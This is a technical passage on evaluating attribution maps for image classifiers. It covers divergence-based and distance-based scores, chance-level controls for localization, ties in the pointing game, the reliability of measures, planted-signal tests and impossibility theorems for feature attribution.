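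A few pictures with zeros inside the mask can therefore dominate a dataset's average. Reporting the constant, the number of such pictures and the median makes the result easier to interpret. Bylinskii and colleagues also point out that compressed image files may not preserve very small values. Saving a smoothed map as a JPEG could undo the smoothing.

Adding the forward and reverse divergences gives a symmetric measure. Bylinskii and colleagues recommend it for comparing two maps when neither is the ground truth. With a hard-edged mask, it still needs smoothing, because the reverse divergence is infinite for any map that puts weight outside the mask.

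### Jensen-Shannon divergence, similarity and correlation

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinite values without an added constant. It compares both distributions with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

M is above zero wherever P or Q is, so neither term can be infinite. The result is symmetric and cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

*Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) uses this divergence to compare two models' attribution maps instead of a map and a mask. It selects the test images on which maps from standard CLIP differ most from maps from versions trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to the image. The standard model's maps tended to be diffuse, while the other versions' maps were more concentrated on objects. This contrast was especially strong in the selected images, as expected, since they were chosen for high divergence,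 so they should not be taken as typical.

Similarity, also called histogram intersection, adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, show that it equals 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences. With a uniform mask, similarity is mass precision minus the total score that mask pixels have above their equal share. The uneven map exceeds that share by 0.013 on each of ten cells, so its similarity is 0.70 − 0.13 = 0.57.

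Pearson's correlation coefficient measures the strength of the linear relationship between the map's values and the mask's. Adding a constant to the map or multiplying it by a positive number does not change the coefficient.

| Measure | Perfect value | Even map | Uneven map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass precision | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence, mask to map | 0 | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
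| Similarity | 1 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Correlation | 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The even map has a correlation of 1, although 30% of its score lies on the background. The map has one value inside the mask and a lower one outside, and correlation doesn't depend on how large the lower value is.

### Earth mover's distance

Unlike the measures in the table, earth mover's distance depends on how far a misplaced score is from the mask. It treats the map as a pile of earth and computes the least work needed to reshape it into the mask distribution, where work is the amount moved multiplied by the distance. If 30% of a map's score has to move two cells on average, the earth mover's distance is 0.30 × 2 = 0.6. If it has to move eight cells on average, the earth mover's distance is 2.4, but Kullback-Leibler divergence could be the same in both cases.

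This makes the measure useful when the mask's borders are imprecise, because a score just outside the outline increases the divergence only slightly. The measure also takes more computation than the others, since the best way to move the score depends on all pixels at once. Bylinskii and colleagues reduced both maps to 1/32 of their size before computing it.

Published values are not always on the same scale. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) and *EXACT* (2024), two benchmarks for attribution methods, divide the cost by the largest distance between two pixels and subtract the result from 1, so a perfect map scores 1. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) leaves out the subtraction, so a perfect map scores 0 and higher values are worse.

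### What eye-fixation research found

Attribution researchers took most of these measures from work on human gaze. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) uses earth mover's distance and Kullback-Leibler divergence, and cites a review of eye-fixation metrics to justify treating maps as probability distributions. *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques* (2023) relies on the same review. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) pairs Kullback-Leibler divergence with similarity.

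Bylinskii and colleagues tested how the measures change when part of a map is missing. They recorded where 39 people looked in each of 300 photographs and blurred the fixations into a continuous map for each photograph. They then set a random part of each map's above-average pixels to zero and scored the altered map against the original. The table shows how much worse the score became, as a share of the difference between a perfect score and the score of a completely uniform map.

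| Above-average pixels removed | Earth mover's distance | Correlation | Similarity | Kullback-Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2% | 15% | 33% | 122% |
| 50% | 3% | 30% | 61% | 270% |
| 75% | 17% | 50% | 82% | 391% |

Removing a quarter of these pixels already made the map's Kullback-Leibler divergence worse than that of a map with the same value everywhere. Earth mover's distance barely changed because the gaps were scattered, so nearby scores only had to move a short distance to fill them. It would increase more if the map missed one large part of an object, because the scores would have to move further.

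Extra highlighted areas affect correlation in the same way as missing ones, but they affect similarity less than missing ones do. Their effect on earth mover's distance grows with their distance from the ground truth. They affect Kullback-Leibler divergence from the mask to the map only by reducing the share of the map's total score that falls inside the mask.

Because Kullback-Leibler divergence is sensitive to zeros, it can rank an uninformative map above an informative one. Bylinskii and colleagues used one person's fixation map to predict where other people looked. Its divergence averaged 6.19, worse than the 2.09 for a uniform map, which contains no information about the photograph. The person's map did worse because many of its areas were close to zero, and other people looked at some of them. On correlation, the person's map scored 0.53 and the uniform map 0.

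Earth mover's distance can also give a better score to a map that highlights the wrong place. Bylinskii and colleagues found that when people looked at several places, a prediction between them could score better than one that captured only some of them. Suppose three small mugs stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 10 cells. If a map highlights only one mug, two thirds of the highlighting has to move 10 cells, so the distance is 6.7. If it highlights the empty table in the middle instead, all of the highlighting has to move 5.8 cells, so the distance is 5.8, which is a better score.

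These differences affect which model ranks first. Bylinskii and colleagues compared how models on the MIT benchmark ranked under eight measures. Correlation, similarity, earth mover's distance and two measures based on individual fixations gave similar rankings, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.98. Kullback-Leibler divergence was among the measures that agreed least with these, mainly because it is sensitive to zeros. Borji (2018), in *Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era*, also reports that rankings often disagree, but says researchers generally regard the measures as complementary.

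Kümmerer and his coauthors invented a distribution of fixations, so that they knew the true one, and derived from it the map that should score best on each of seven measures. No single map was best on all seven. For correlation and Kullback-Leibler divergence, the best map was the true distribution blurred as much as the recorded fixations. For similarity, it was slightly more concentrated. They then derived a separate map for each measure from each of six existing models. When each measure was applied to the maps derived for it, all seven ranked the models in the same order.

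Much of the earlier disagreement therefore came from the form of the maps, not from what the models had learned about gaze. Similarly, one attribution method may look worse than another only because its maps are sharper. The remedy is harder to apply to attribution maps, because Kümmerer and colleagues start with a gaze model's predicted probability for every place in the picture and convert that prediction to suit each measure. An attribution map makes no such prediction, and adjusting it until it fits the mask would remove the information about the classifier. Analysts can still apply the same blur and constant to every map and check whether the ranking changes with different settings.

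People's impressions are not a reliable check on these measures either. In *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2018) showed 16 people pairs of predicted gaze maps and asked which looked more like the ground truth. Across 8,400 questions, weighted by how strongly the participants agreed, a symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence picked the same map as the participants 42.9% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The best existing measure reached 72.8%. Xia and colleagues say that low agreement does not make a measure unsuitable. But a map can look right and still have a poor divergence, so example pictures cannot replace the measured values.

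### Whether a uniform mask is a sensible target

Distributional measures suit eye fixations because a fixation map is naturally a distribution, with higher values in the areas people looked at more often. An evidence mask only records which pixels count as evidence. Dividing the mask by its area turns it into a distribution, but also assumes that an ideal map would give all of those pixels the same score.

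Few good classifiers would meet that standard. Suppose a model recognises a dog mostly by its face, which makes up a quarter of the dog. A faithful map spreads 90% of its score evenly over the face and 10% evenly over the rest of the dog, with none on the background. Its mass precision is a perfect 1.00, but its Kullback-Leibler divergence is 1.19 nats. A map that puts 70% of its score on the background and spreads the rest evenly over the dog has almost the same divergence, 1.20 nats.

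*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* argues that, because a model may use only some of the important pixels, evaluations of attribution methods should penalize scores outside the ground truth heavily and missed pixels lightly. It therefore adds importance mass error, which is 1 minus mass precision. It also reports earth mover's distance, which still compares the scores with an even spread over the ground truth. The *EXACT* benchmark makes this explicit by interpreting a perfect score as even coverage. But moving a score from a dog's face to its body adds less to the distance than moving it from a distant background, so earth mover's distance penalizes partial coverage less severely than Kullback-Leibler divergence does.

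Researchers face the same choice when they train a model to keep its attribution inside a marked box. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) compares several penalties. One, based on the absolute differences between the map and the mask, pushes the model towards uniform attribution within the box. Another, based on mass precision, lets the model learn which parts of the box to use, and the study found that it still guided models effectively. A uniform target also has a drawback specific to boxes, because an even map puts part of its score on the background inside the box.

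Requiring even coverage is reasonable when the task needs all of the evidence. A classifier that grades a disease by the number of lesions should use every lesion, so a map that highlights only one of three leaves out important evidence. The unevenness term would reveal this omission, which mass precision would miss. A uniform mask still gives large lesions more weight than small ones, so the analyst may prefer to assign each lesion the same total weight, spread evenly within its outline.

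For most other tasks, only the −ln m term of the divergence is relevant to whether the model used the right evidence, because the unevenness term just describes how concentrated the map is within the object.

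## Comparing the scores with chance

To interpret a score, the analyst needs to know the chance level, which is the score an uninformative region would get. For example, a precision of 0.80 is strong if the evidence mask covers 5% of the image, but no better than chance if it covers 80%.

### A region of random pixels

Suppose an image has N pixels and the |A| pixels of the attended region are a random selection. Each one lands in the evidence mask with probability |G|/N, so the expected overlap is |A| × |G| / N. Dividing this by |A| gives the expected precision, and dividing it by |G| gives the expected recall:

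- Chance precision = |G|/N, the mask's share of the image
- Chance recall = |A|/N, the region's own share of the image

In the 100-cell example, the mask has 20 cells, the region has 15 and they share 12. Chance precision is 0.20 and chance recall is 0.15. The observed values, 0.80 and 0.60, are both four times as high. The two ratios are always equal, because each is the observed overlap divided by the overlap expected by chance, here 12/3, so it is enough to report one.

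The overlap cannot exceed the smaller of the two areas, so this ratio cannot exceed N divided by the larger area, which is 5 in the example. If the mask fills half the picture, the ratio cannot exceed 2. A ratio of 1.9 would be nearly perfect for that mask but mediocre in the example, so readers need to know what share of the picture the mask fills to interpret the ratio.

Other measures have their own chance levels. A map with the same value everywhere has a mass precision equal to the share of the image that the mask covers. Pixel accuracy, the share of all pixels on which region and mask agree, has a much higher baseline. It is 0.89 in the example, but even an empty region would score 0.80 because it agrees with the mask on all the background. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares attribution methods on six architectures and finds that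 pixel accuracy separates them less than intersection over union and F1 do. It gives the related reason that pixel accuracy does not penalise false positives relative to the size of the object.

### Centred objects and compact regions

Random pixels are too easy a baseline to beat, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle and attribution maps, especially coarse ones, tend to highlight a few compact areas instead of scattered dots.

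In a 10 by 10 grid of the 100 cells, the mask could be a block of four rows by five columns near the middle, and the attended region a block of three rows by five columns. If 15 cells were picked individually at random, at least 12 would fall in the mask about once in 24 million tries. But the attended block fits into the grid in 48 positions, and in six of them it covers at least 12 mask cells, so a randomly placed block reaches the observed overlap one time in eight.

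The block's average precision over the 48 positions is 0.35, not 0.20, because a block that must fit inside the frame covers the middle more often than the edges. With the mask in a corner, the average would be 0.19. The simple formula applies to scattered pixels and can be wrong for compact regions, even when both areas are known.

Researchers who train networks on image labels alone and then use them to locate objects have faced this problem for years. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) uses a blurred spot in the middle of every image as a baseline that involves no learning. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) defines such a spot by the formula exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance from the centre and σ is a quarter of the image's width. The choice of σ affects the score because software tries only a fixed list of thresholds. If it could try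 every threshold, some threshold would produce a centred box of any desired size, whatever the value of σ. A paper that uses this control should therefore state its σ.

Such comparisons can show that a field has progressed less than it seemed. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, restricted the use of location annotations to a small set of images separate from the test set. Under that protocol, the five most recent methods did not improve much on class activation mapping (CAM), Grad-CAM's predecessor, which combines a network's feature maps using the weights of its final layer. The methods also did worse than a model trained directly on the few annotated images.

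In the pointing game, the simplest control always points at the centre of the image. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a hit rate of 27.8% for this control, compared with 37.7% for plain gradients and 49.7% for the contrastive form of excitation backpropagation, the method introduced with the game. Plain gradients therefore beat a method that ignores the image by about ten percentage points. Trędowicz and colleagues also list similar controls beside their video methods. The control maps stay the same when the researchers randomise the network's weights or change the target class.

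### Regions built from whole segments

FocaLogic needs a different control because its attended regions consist of whole segments. In the earlier seven-region picture, regions 1 to 4 formed the mask and covered 0.30 of the picture. Average precision was 0.87, which looks almost three times the chance level.

The largest background segment covers 0.60 of the picture, so no set with an area of 0.20 or 0.25 can contain it. The 14 combinations of segments with an area of 0.20 have an average precision of 0.75, and the 12 with an area of 0.25 average 0.77. Random sets of the same sizes as the three minimal sufficient sets would have an average precision of 0.76, so the model's 0.87 is only slightly better than chance.

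The numbers in that picture are invented, but the effect will occur wherever the background is one large segment, such as a clear sky. An analyst can estimate it by sampling random combinations of segments with about the same total area as each minimal sufficient set.

### When a random point wins most of the time

The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues shows how high a chance level can be. Its 1,000 test pictures come from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines. For the pointing game, the researchers replaced each outline with the tightest box around it. The boxes covered 59% of the picture on average, and a random point landed inside the box 61% of the time.

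On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods that could run had a hit rate of at least 92%, so the test barely distinguished them. Grad-CAM had a perfect score on three other networks. On EfficientViT-B2, however, it hit the box in only 55% of pictures, which is informative because a random point would have hit it more often.

Nishankar and colleagues then computed mass precision against the exact outlines for six gradient and class-activation methods. The chance level was 0.18, the average share of a picture that the objects fill. The table compares Grad-CAM with VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient at each pixel varies when noise is added to the picture.

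| Network | Grad-CAM, hits in box (chance 0.61) | VarGrad, hits in box (chance 0.61) | Grad-CAM, mass precision (chance 0.18) | VarGrad, mass precision (chance 0.18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
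| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM's three perfect scores came from maps with only 51% to 60% of their total mass on the object. VarGrad's mass precision equals or exceeds Grad-CAM's on five of the eight networks. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that much of Grad-CAM's apparent lead came from the boxes.

The comparison, however, makes two changes at once, replacing boxes with outlines and the map's highest point with its total score. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) hints at their separate effects, because it plays the pointing game against exact outlines, though on a different selection of ImageNet-S pictures. Grad-CAM's highest point on ResNet-50 fell on the object in 87% of them. Using outlines alone therefore seems to lower the score moderately, and much of the drop from 0.98 to 0.58 probably comes from the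 low values that Grad-CAM spreads around its peak.

### Ties for the highest point

The pointing game assumes that a map has one highest-scoring pixel. KernelSHAP estimates how much each image patch contributes by switching combinations of patches on and off, and it gives every pixel in a patch the same score. *Playing the Network Backward* divided each picture into 80 patches, so several hundred pixels typically shared the top score. The software counted a hit if any of those pixels lay on the object.

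Under this rule, KernelSHAP had the highest pointing game score on ViT-B/16, at 96%, compared with 87% for a form of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and 86% for one version of the paper's own method. When the researchers instead scored a single pixel drawn at random from the tied patch, KernelSHAP fell below their method. KernelSHAP also had lower mass precision than Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, 0.57 compared with 0.64, which suggests a less accurate map. On VGG-16, the two methods that score whole patches, KernelSHAP and LIME, reached 95% and 97%, while no other method exceeded 84%, so the rule may have inflated those results as well.

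Ties raise the chance level along with the score. If a map on the 10 by 10 grid consists of two-by-two blocks, 9 of the 25 blocks overlap the central mask. A random block therefore scores a hit 36% of the time under the lenient rule, although the mask fills only 20% of the grid. Scoring the share of tied pixels that lie inside the mask removes this advantage and gives the same result as averaging over repeated random picks from the tied pixels.

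### Moving the model's own box

Qiu applied a stricter control to chest X-rays by moving the box that the model's own map produced, rather than inventing a region. The moved box has the same dimensions, so any difference in score comes only from its position.

Qiu trained classifiers on image labels, made a map for each annotated finding and kept the pixels above half of the map's range. The predicted box was the smallest rectangle around the largest connected group of these pixels. Each of the 984 annotated boxes counted as found if its overlap with the predicted box reached a threshold, usually 0.1. Qiu measured overlap both as intersection over union and as the share of the predicted box that lay inside the annotation, which is the box's precision.

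Each prediction has three controls: a shifted copy of the box, a copy in a random position and a copy at the centre of the image. The model counts as better than chance on a finding only if it does better than the best control for that finding, and the difference is statistically significant in all three training runs after a correction for testing several findings.

The study compares CAM, Grad-CAM and Qiu's own method, PACE. PACE multiplies the CAM map by a second map, which shows how unusual each patch looks compared with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays. The second map comes from a network trained without disease labels.

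| Box from | ChestX-ray14, precision | ChestX-ray14, intersection over union | CheXlocalize, precision | CheXlocalize, intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 10 |
| PACE | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| Radiologists | – | – | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Radiologists, roles swapped | – | – | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

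The ChestX-ray14 results are for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network. On two other networks, CAM and Grad-CAM again beat their controls on only two to four findings. On CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM averaged 0.598 across findings, slightly below the 0.606 of its strongest controls, so its boxes would have done as well or better if placed without looking at the image.

ChestX-ray14 has boxes for eight findings, but the totals are out of seven because Qiu excludes cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The heart is large and lies in nearly the same place in every chest X-ray. A control the same size as CAM's box reached the precision threshold for every case of cardiomegaly, so the model could not do better. CAM's average was 0.490 with cardiomegaly included and 0.417 without it. The denominators on CheXlocalize vary for the same reason.

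A low score can still contain real information. Grad-CAM found only 13% of lung nodules, but in each training run the model's box found 7 to 10 nodules that the control missed, and the control found none that the model's box missed. The average across findings obscures this result because it includes larger findings that are easier to locate.

The radiologists' scores show that it is possible to beat the controls. Qiu treated one group's outlines as the prediction and the other group's as the truth, and used the same three controls. By intersection over union, the radiologists beat the controls on seven of eight findings, but on only four when Qiu swapped the groups' roles, because one group drew smaller outlines. When the boxes were drawn another way, the radiologists beat the controls on four or five of seven findings. Qiu points out that the comparison includes only findings that both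 groups had marked, which makes the radiologists' task easier than the models'.

The map of unusual patches, which does not depend on the classifier, averaged an intersection over union of 0.504 when used alone, compared with 0.484 for CAM and 0.533 for Grad-CAM. Qiu does not claim that the three are equivalent, and Grad-CAM was significantly better in two of the three runs. Even so, a map can score in this range without any information about what the classifier relied on.

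### Box size, threshold and box rule

Moving the box removes the effect of its size when a model is compared with its own control, but not when two methods are compared with each other. If a predicted box is ρ times as large as the annotation, the overlap is at most the annotation's area and the union is at least ρ times that area. Intersection over union therefore cannot exceed 1/ρ, however well the box is centred.

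The typical CAM box was 5.92 times as large as the annotation, which caps its score at 0.17. Grad-CAM's was 2.80 times as large, for a cap of 0.36, and PACE's was 1.40 times as large, for a cap of 0.71. At a threshold of 0.1, an oversized box can pass by enclosing the finding, but at 0.5, any box more than twice the annotation's size must fail. Precision instead favors smaller boxes, because shrinking a box can raise its score without improving its position.

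When Qiu raised the threshold for extracting the box from 50% to 75% of the map's range, CAM's boxes shrank to 1.45 times the size of the annotation. The share of findings with an overlap of at least 0.1 rose from 53% to 59%, while the share with an overlap of at least 0.5 fell from 14% to 6%. At the common threshold of 50%, PACE scored 10.8 percentage points higher than CAM. With boxes of similar size, the gap was 5.0 points, so about half of the original gap came from CAM's oversized boxes.

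On CheXlocalize, size affected the comparison in the other direction. PACE's boxes were smaller than the annotations, and it scored 5.6 points lower than CAM at the common threshold. After Qiu adjusted the thresholds to equalise the areas, PACE scored 1.3 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The rule for turning highlighted pixels into a box had the largest effect on PACE. Qiu tried drawing the box around the largest connected piece, the piece containing the map's highest point, or all highlighted pixels. The table shows the share of the 984 findings with an intersection over union of at least 0.1.

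| Map | Largest piece | Piece with the highest point | All pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.527 | 0.522 | 0.507 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.569 | 0.561 | 0.557 |
| PACE | 0.636 | 0.420 | 0.440 |

PACE is the best of the three under the first rule and the worst under the other two. Its maps break into separate spots, and the highest point is often in a spot that isn't on the finding. Across 13 kinds of map, the more fragmented the map, the more its score depended on the rule (rank correlation 0.90). Most of the 13 share components, and Qiu treats the relationship as a diagnostic, not a general law. A researcher who tested only CAM could reasonably have concluded that the rule makes no difference.

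Qiu acknowledges that PACE was designed using the same 984 boxes that later produced its scores, because ChestX-ray14 has no separate boxes for tuning. Repeating the selection on half of the patients led to the same design, but those patients had already influenced it. When Qiu applied the finished method to CheXlocalize without adjustment, it beat Grad-CAM and lost to CAM. The results for CAM and Grad-CAM are more reliable, because Qiu did not design those methods and took the controls from Choe and colleagues. Using the strongest of three controls also makes the test strict. In simulations without any real difference, the test produced a false win about 0.1% of the time, so the counts in the table are likely to be too low rather than too high.

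### Running the controls

An analyst can combine these controls in one procedure:

1. Fix the threshold, the box rule and the treatment of ties on images that will not be used for the final scores.
2. For every test image, make copies of the attended region in random positions, at the centre and a short distance from its original place. For a map without a threshold, use a centred spot and the model's map for a different image.
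3. Put the copies through exactly the same steps as the original, including any scaling, and score them against the same mask.
4. Report the model's score beside the strongest control, separately for each class and for small, medium and large masks.
5. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling images or patients, and compare methods with a paired test.

The map from a different image is a demanding control because it keeps the method's smoothness and any tendency to highlight the centre, and loses only the connection with the image being scored.

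Separating the results by object size matters because chance precision rises with the mask's share of the image. Suppose masks fill 60% of the image in half of a dataset and 10% in the other half. One model has a precision of 0.60 on the large objects and 0.50 on the small ones, and another has 0.90 and 0.20. Both average 0.55. The first model is at the simple chance level on large objects and at five times that level on small ones, while the second is at 1.5 times chance on large objects and twice chance on small ones. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that their averages could hide failures on small objects, since they did not break down the results by category.

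Resampling, or bootstrapping, means drawing a new set of images from the test set with replacement, computing the score again and repeating this many times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. The analyst has to draw images rather than boxes, because boxes in one image share the same map. This choice makes little difference for ChestX-ray14, which has 1.12 annotated boxes per image, but it matters more for CheXlocalize, which has 4.70. If patients contribute several images, the analyst should draw patients instead.

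A paired test compares two methods, or a model and its control, on the same images. When each outcome is a hit or a miss, McNemar's test uses only the images on which one succeeds and the other fails. In the training run where the model found 10 nodules that the control missed, and the control found none that the model missed, the probability of a split this one-sided in either direction by chance is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002.

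Testing many classes produces some wins by chance, and the Holm correction allows for this. It orders the probabilities from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests not yet passed. For nodules, Grad-CAM won 7 cases to none in the weakest of the three runs, a probability of 0.016. On precision, four tests remained at that point, so the correction raised the value to 0.063, above the usual limit of 0.05. Qiu therefore did not count nodules as a win for Grad-CAM on precision, but did on intersection over union.

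### Whether the measure itself is reliable

A score can beat chance on average and still be too erratic to rank methods. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) proposes testing the measures themselves with concepts from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. In psychometrics, a test is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A reliable test can still be invalid. For example, the pointing game could rank methods consistently because some of them always highlight the centre of the image.

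Faithfulness correlation, one of the measures in the August 2026 benchmark, is unreliable. It replaces random groups of pixels and checks whether the model's output changes in line with the map's scores. The averages for all methods and networks lay between −0.07 and 0.09, while results for single images typically varied by 0.22 to 0.25 around their average. A test found no evidence that the methods differed (p = 0.57). Nishankar and colleagues limit this conclusion to the standard settings, with 20 random groups per image.

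The pointing game separated the methods, but only coarsely. With eight networks, two methods had to differ by more than 5.3 places in average rank, out of eleven, for the difference to be significant. SmoothGrad had the best average rank but was significantly better only than plain gradients and gradients multiplied by the input. A different choice of networks could therefore change most of the order in a published table of this kind.

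The pointing game's ranking of the methods also depended on the network. The average rank correlation between networks was 0.35 (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 would mean identical rankings and about 0 would mean unrelated ones. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was only 0.17. This is not necessarily a fault of the measure, because a method may really work better on one network than on another. To test the measure alone, an analyst can keep the network fixed, randomly split the images into two halves and rank the methods on each. If the two rankings disagree, the test set is too small or the measure too noisy to support a choice between the methods.

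## Testing whether the model depends on the region

An attribution map can match the mask even when the model relies on something else. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "snowmobile", and a map with a precision of 0.90 highlights the vehicle. An analyst paints snow over the vehicle, and the label stays the same. The analyst then restores the vehicle and replaces the snow with sand, and the label changes, so the model relied on the snow. A second map that highlights the snow correctly shows this, but its precision is only 0.10.

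A localization score above the simple chance level does not show that a map is right, since even the centre control of Trędowicz and colleagues, which ignores the image, the model and the class, had substantial scores. To find out which map is right, researchers have to intervene. They can train a classifier on images for which they know what the evidence must be, or replace parts of an existing classifier's input and record how the output changes.

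### Planted evidence

In an early test of this kind, described in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues placed every bird in their training pictures against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The trained network classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, so they took the background as the ground truth for what the network relied on. They compared it with maps from 15 attribution methods using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1.

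The 97% shows that the network could classify the images from the background alone, but not that it ignored the animals. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a model on the same data and found that it could be accurate on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone and on both together. A map that highlighted the bird might therefore also have been correct.

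Zhou and colleagues removed this ambiguity by making the original content useless for predicting the label. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Take photographs of two bird species that classifiers often confuse.
2. Give each photograph a new label by the toss of a coin, so that the bird no longer predicts the label.
3. Alter part of every photograph with the positive label, and leave the others unchanged. The alteration is a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue.
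4. Train a network on the results and keep it if its accuracy on new photographs exceeds 95%.

A network that does not use the alteration would be right half of the time on average. The test sets had 200 photographs, so it is practically impossible for such a network to reach 95% accuracy by luck. An accurate network must therefore have used the altered area, and a correct map should put almost all of its score there. The same area counts as evidence in the unaltered photographs, because the network can use the absence of a watermark to choose the negative label.

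Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, 70% of which passed the accuracy test. They computed each map's mass precision against the altered area, using the absolute values of the scores. None of the five attribution methods consistently came close to 100%. SHAP, the approach behind KernelSHAP, did best. It put 69% of its score in areas that covered 40% of the image on average, and a random map would put 40% there. The maps often located a watermark better than the absence of one.

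The scores also mostly failed to track changes in what the network used. In this experiment, a network can become more accurate only by relying more on the altered area, so the share of the score in that area should rise during training. It rose consistently only for SHAP with the watermark. For other combinations of method and alteration, the trend was slight or erratic.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, also tested for false alarms. They used hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs, and planted a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in the training images of a single class. To check whether a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class it was planted in.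 They treated a model as relying on the signal if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

The table gives the structural similarity index between the maps for images with the tag and a map that highlights only the tag. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that passes only positive values back through the network.

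| Method | Hands, model relies on tag | Hands, normal model | Knees, model relies on tag | Knees, normal model | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

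The maps highlighted the tag considerably even when the model did not rely on it. For dogs, the plain gradient map resembled the tag more closely for the normal model than for the faulty one. An analyst who saw only one of these maps could hardly tell which kind of model had produced it. The test of whether a model is normal leaves some doubt, because a tag can change the model's confidence without changing the predicted class. But such small effects seem unlikely to explain why the normal models' maps resembled the tag about as closely as the faulty models' maps did.

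Reliance on blur caused the opposite problem and was hard to detect with any of the four methods. Blur has no outline, and a map that highlights a blurred background looks much like one that highlights scenery.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model. The median rating for the faulty model was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the participants had a warning about such signals. Only participants who had the warning and used a method that tests named concepts rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2.

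These experiments, from 2020 to 2022, tested older networks, so their rankings do not show which method is best today. Zhou and colleagues' recommendation of a dry run is still useful. Developers first train a model that must use a known feature, then check that their attribution method highlights it.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some failures have a mathematical cause. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

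The problem appears even in models with a single input, the brightness of one pixel. Two such models both output 0 at the baseline brightness of 0, and 0.5 at the pixel's actual brightness of 0.8. Completeness requires the pixel's score to be 0.5 for both.

- The first model's output rises to 0.5 by the time brightness reaches 0.4, and then stays flat. A small change around 0.8 has no effect.
- The second model's output stays at 0 until brightness reaches 0.7, and then rises steeply. A small change around 0.8 has a large effect.

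The score reflects the total change from the baseline, but the analyst wants to know how the model behaves near the actual image. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a similar pair exists for any two local behaviours the analyst wants to tell apart, provided the models can be moderately complex, as neural networks are. A rule that uses only the scores to decide whether the model depends on a feature is therefore not guaranteed to do better than guessing. In the worst case, it detects dependence no more often than it raises a false alarm. The result also holds for groups of features, and so for regions of an image.

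The theorems leave several possibilities open:

- They do not show that every SHAP or Integrated Gradients map is wrong. The scores may be informative for a particular trained network, but the analyst needs evidence from outside the map to know that.
- They do not apply to methods without the two properties. The values of a Grad-CAM map, for example, need not add up to a difference in output. This exempts Grad-CAM from the proof but gives no assurance that its maps are correct.
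- For sufficiently small changes to a feature, the plain gradient does answer the question. For linear models, most methods do.
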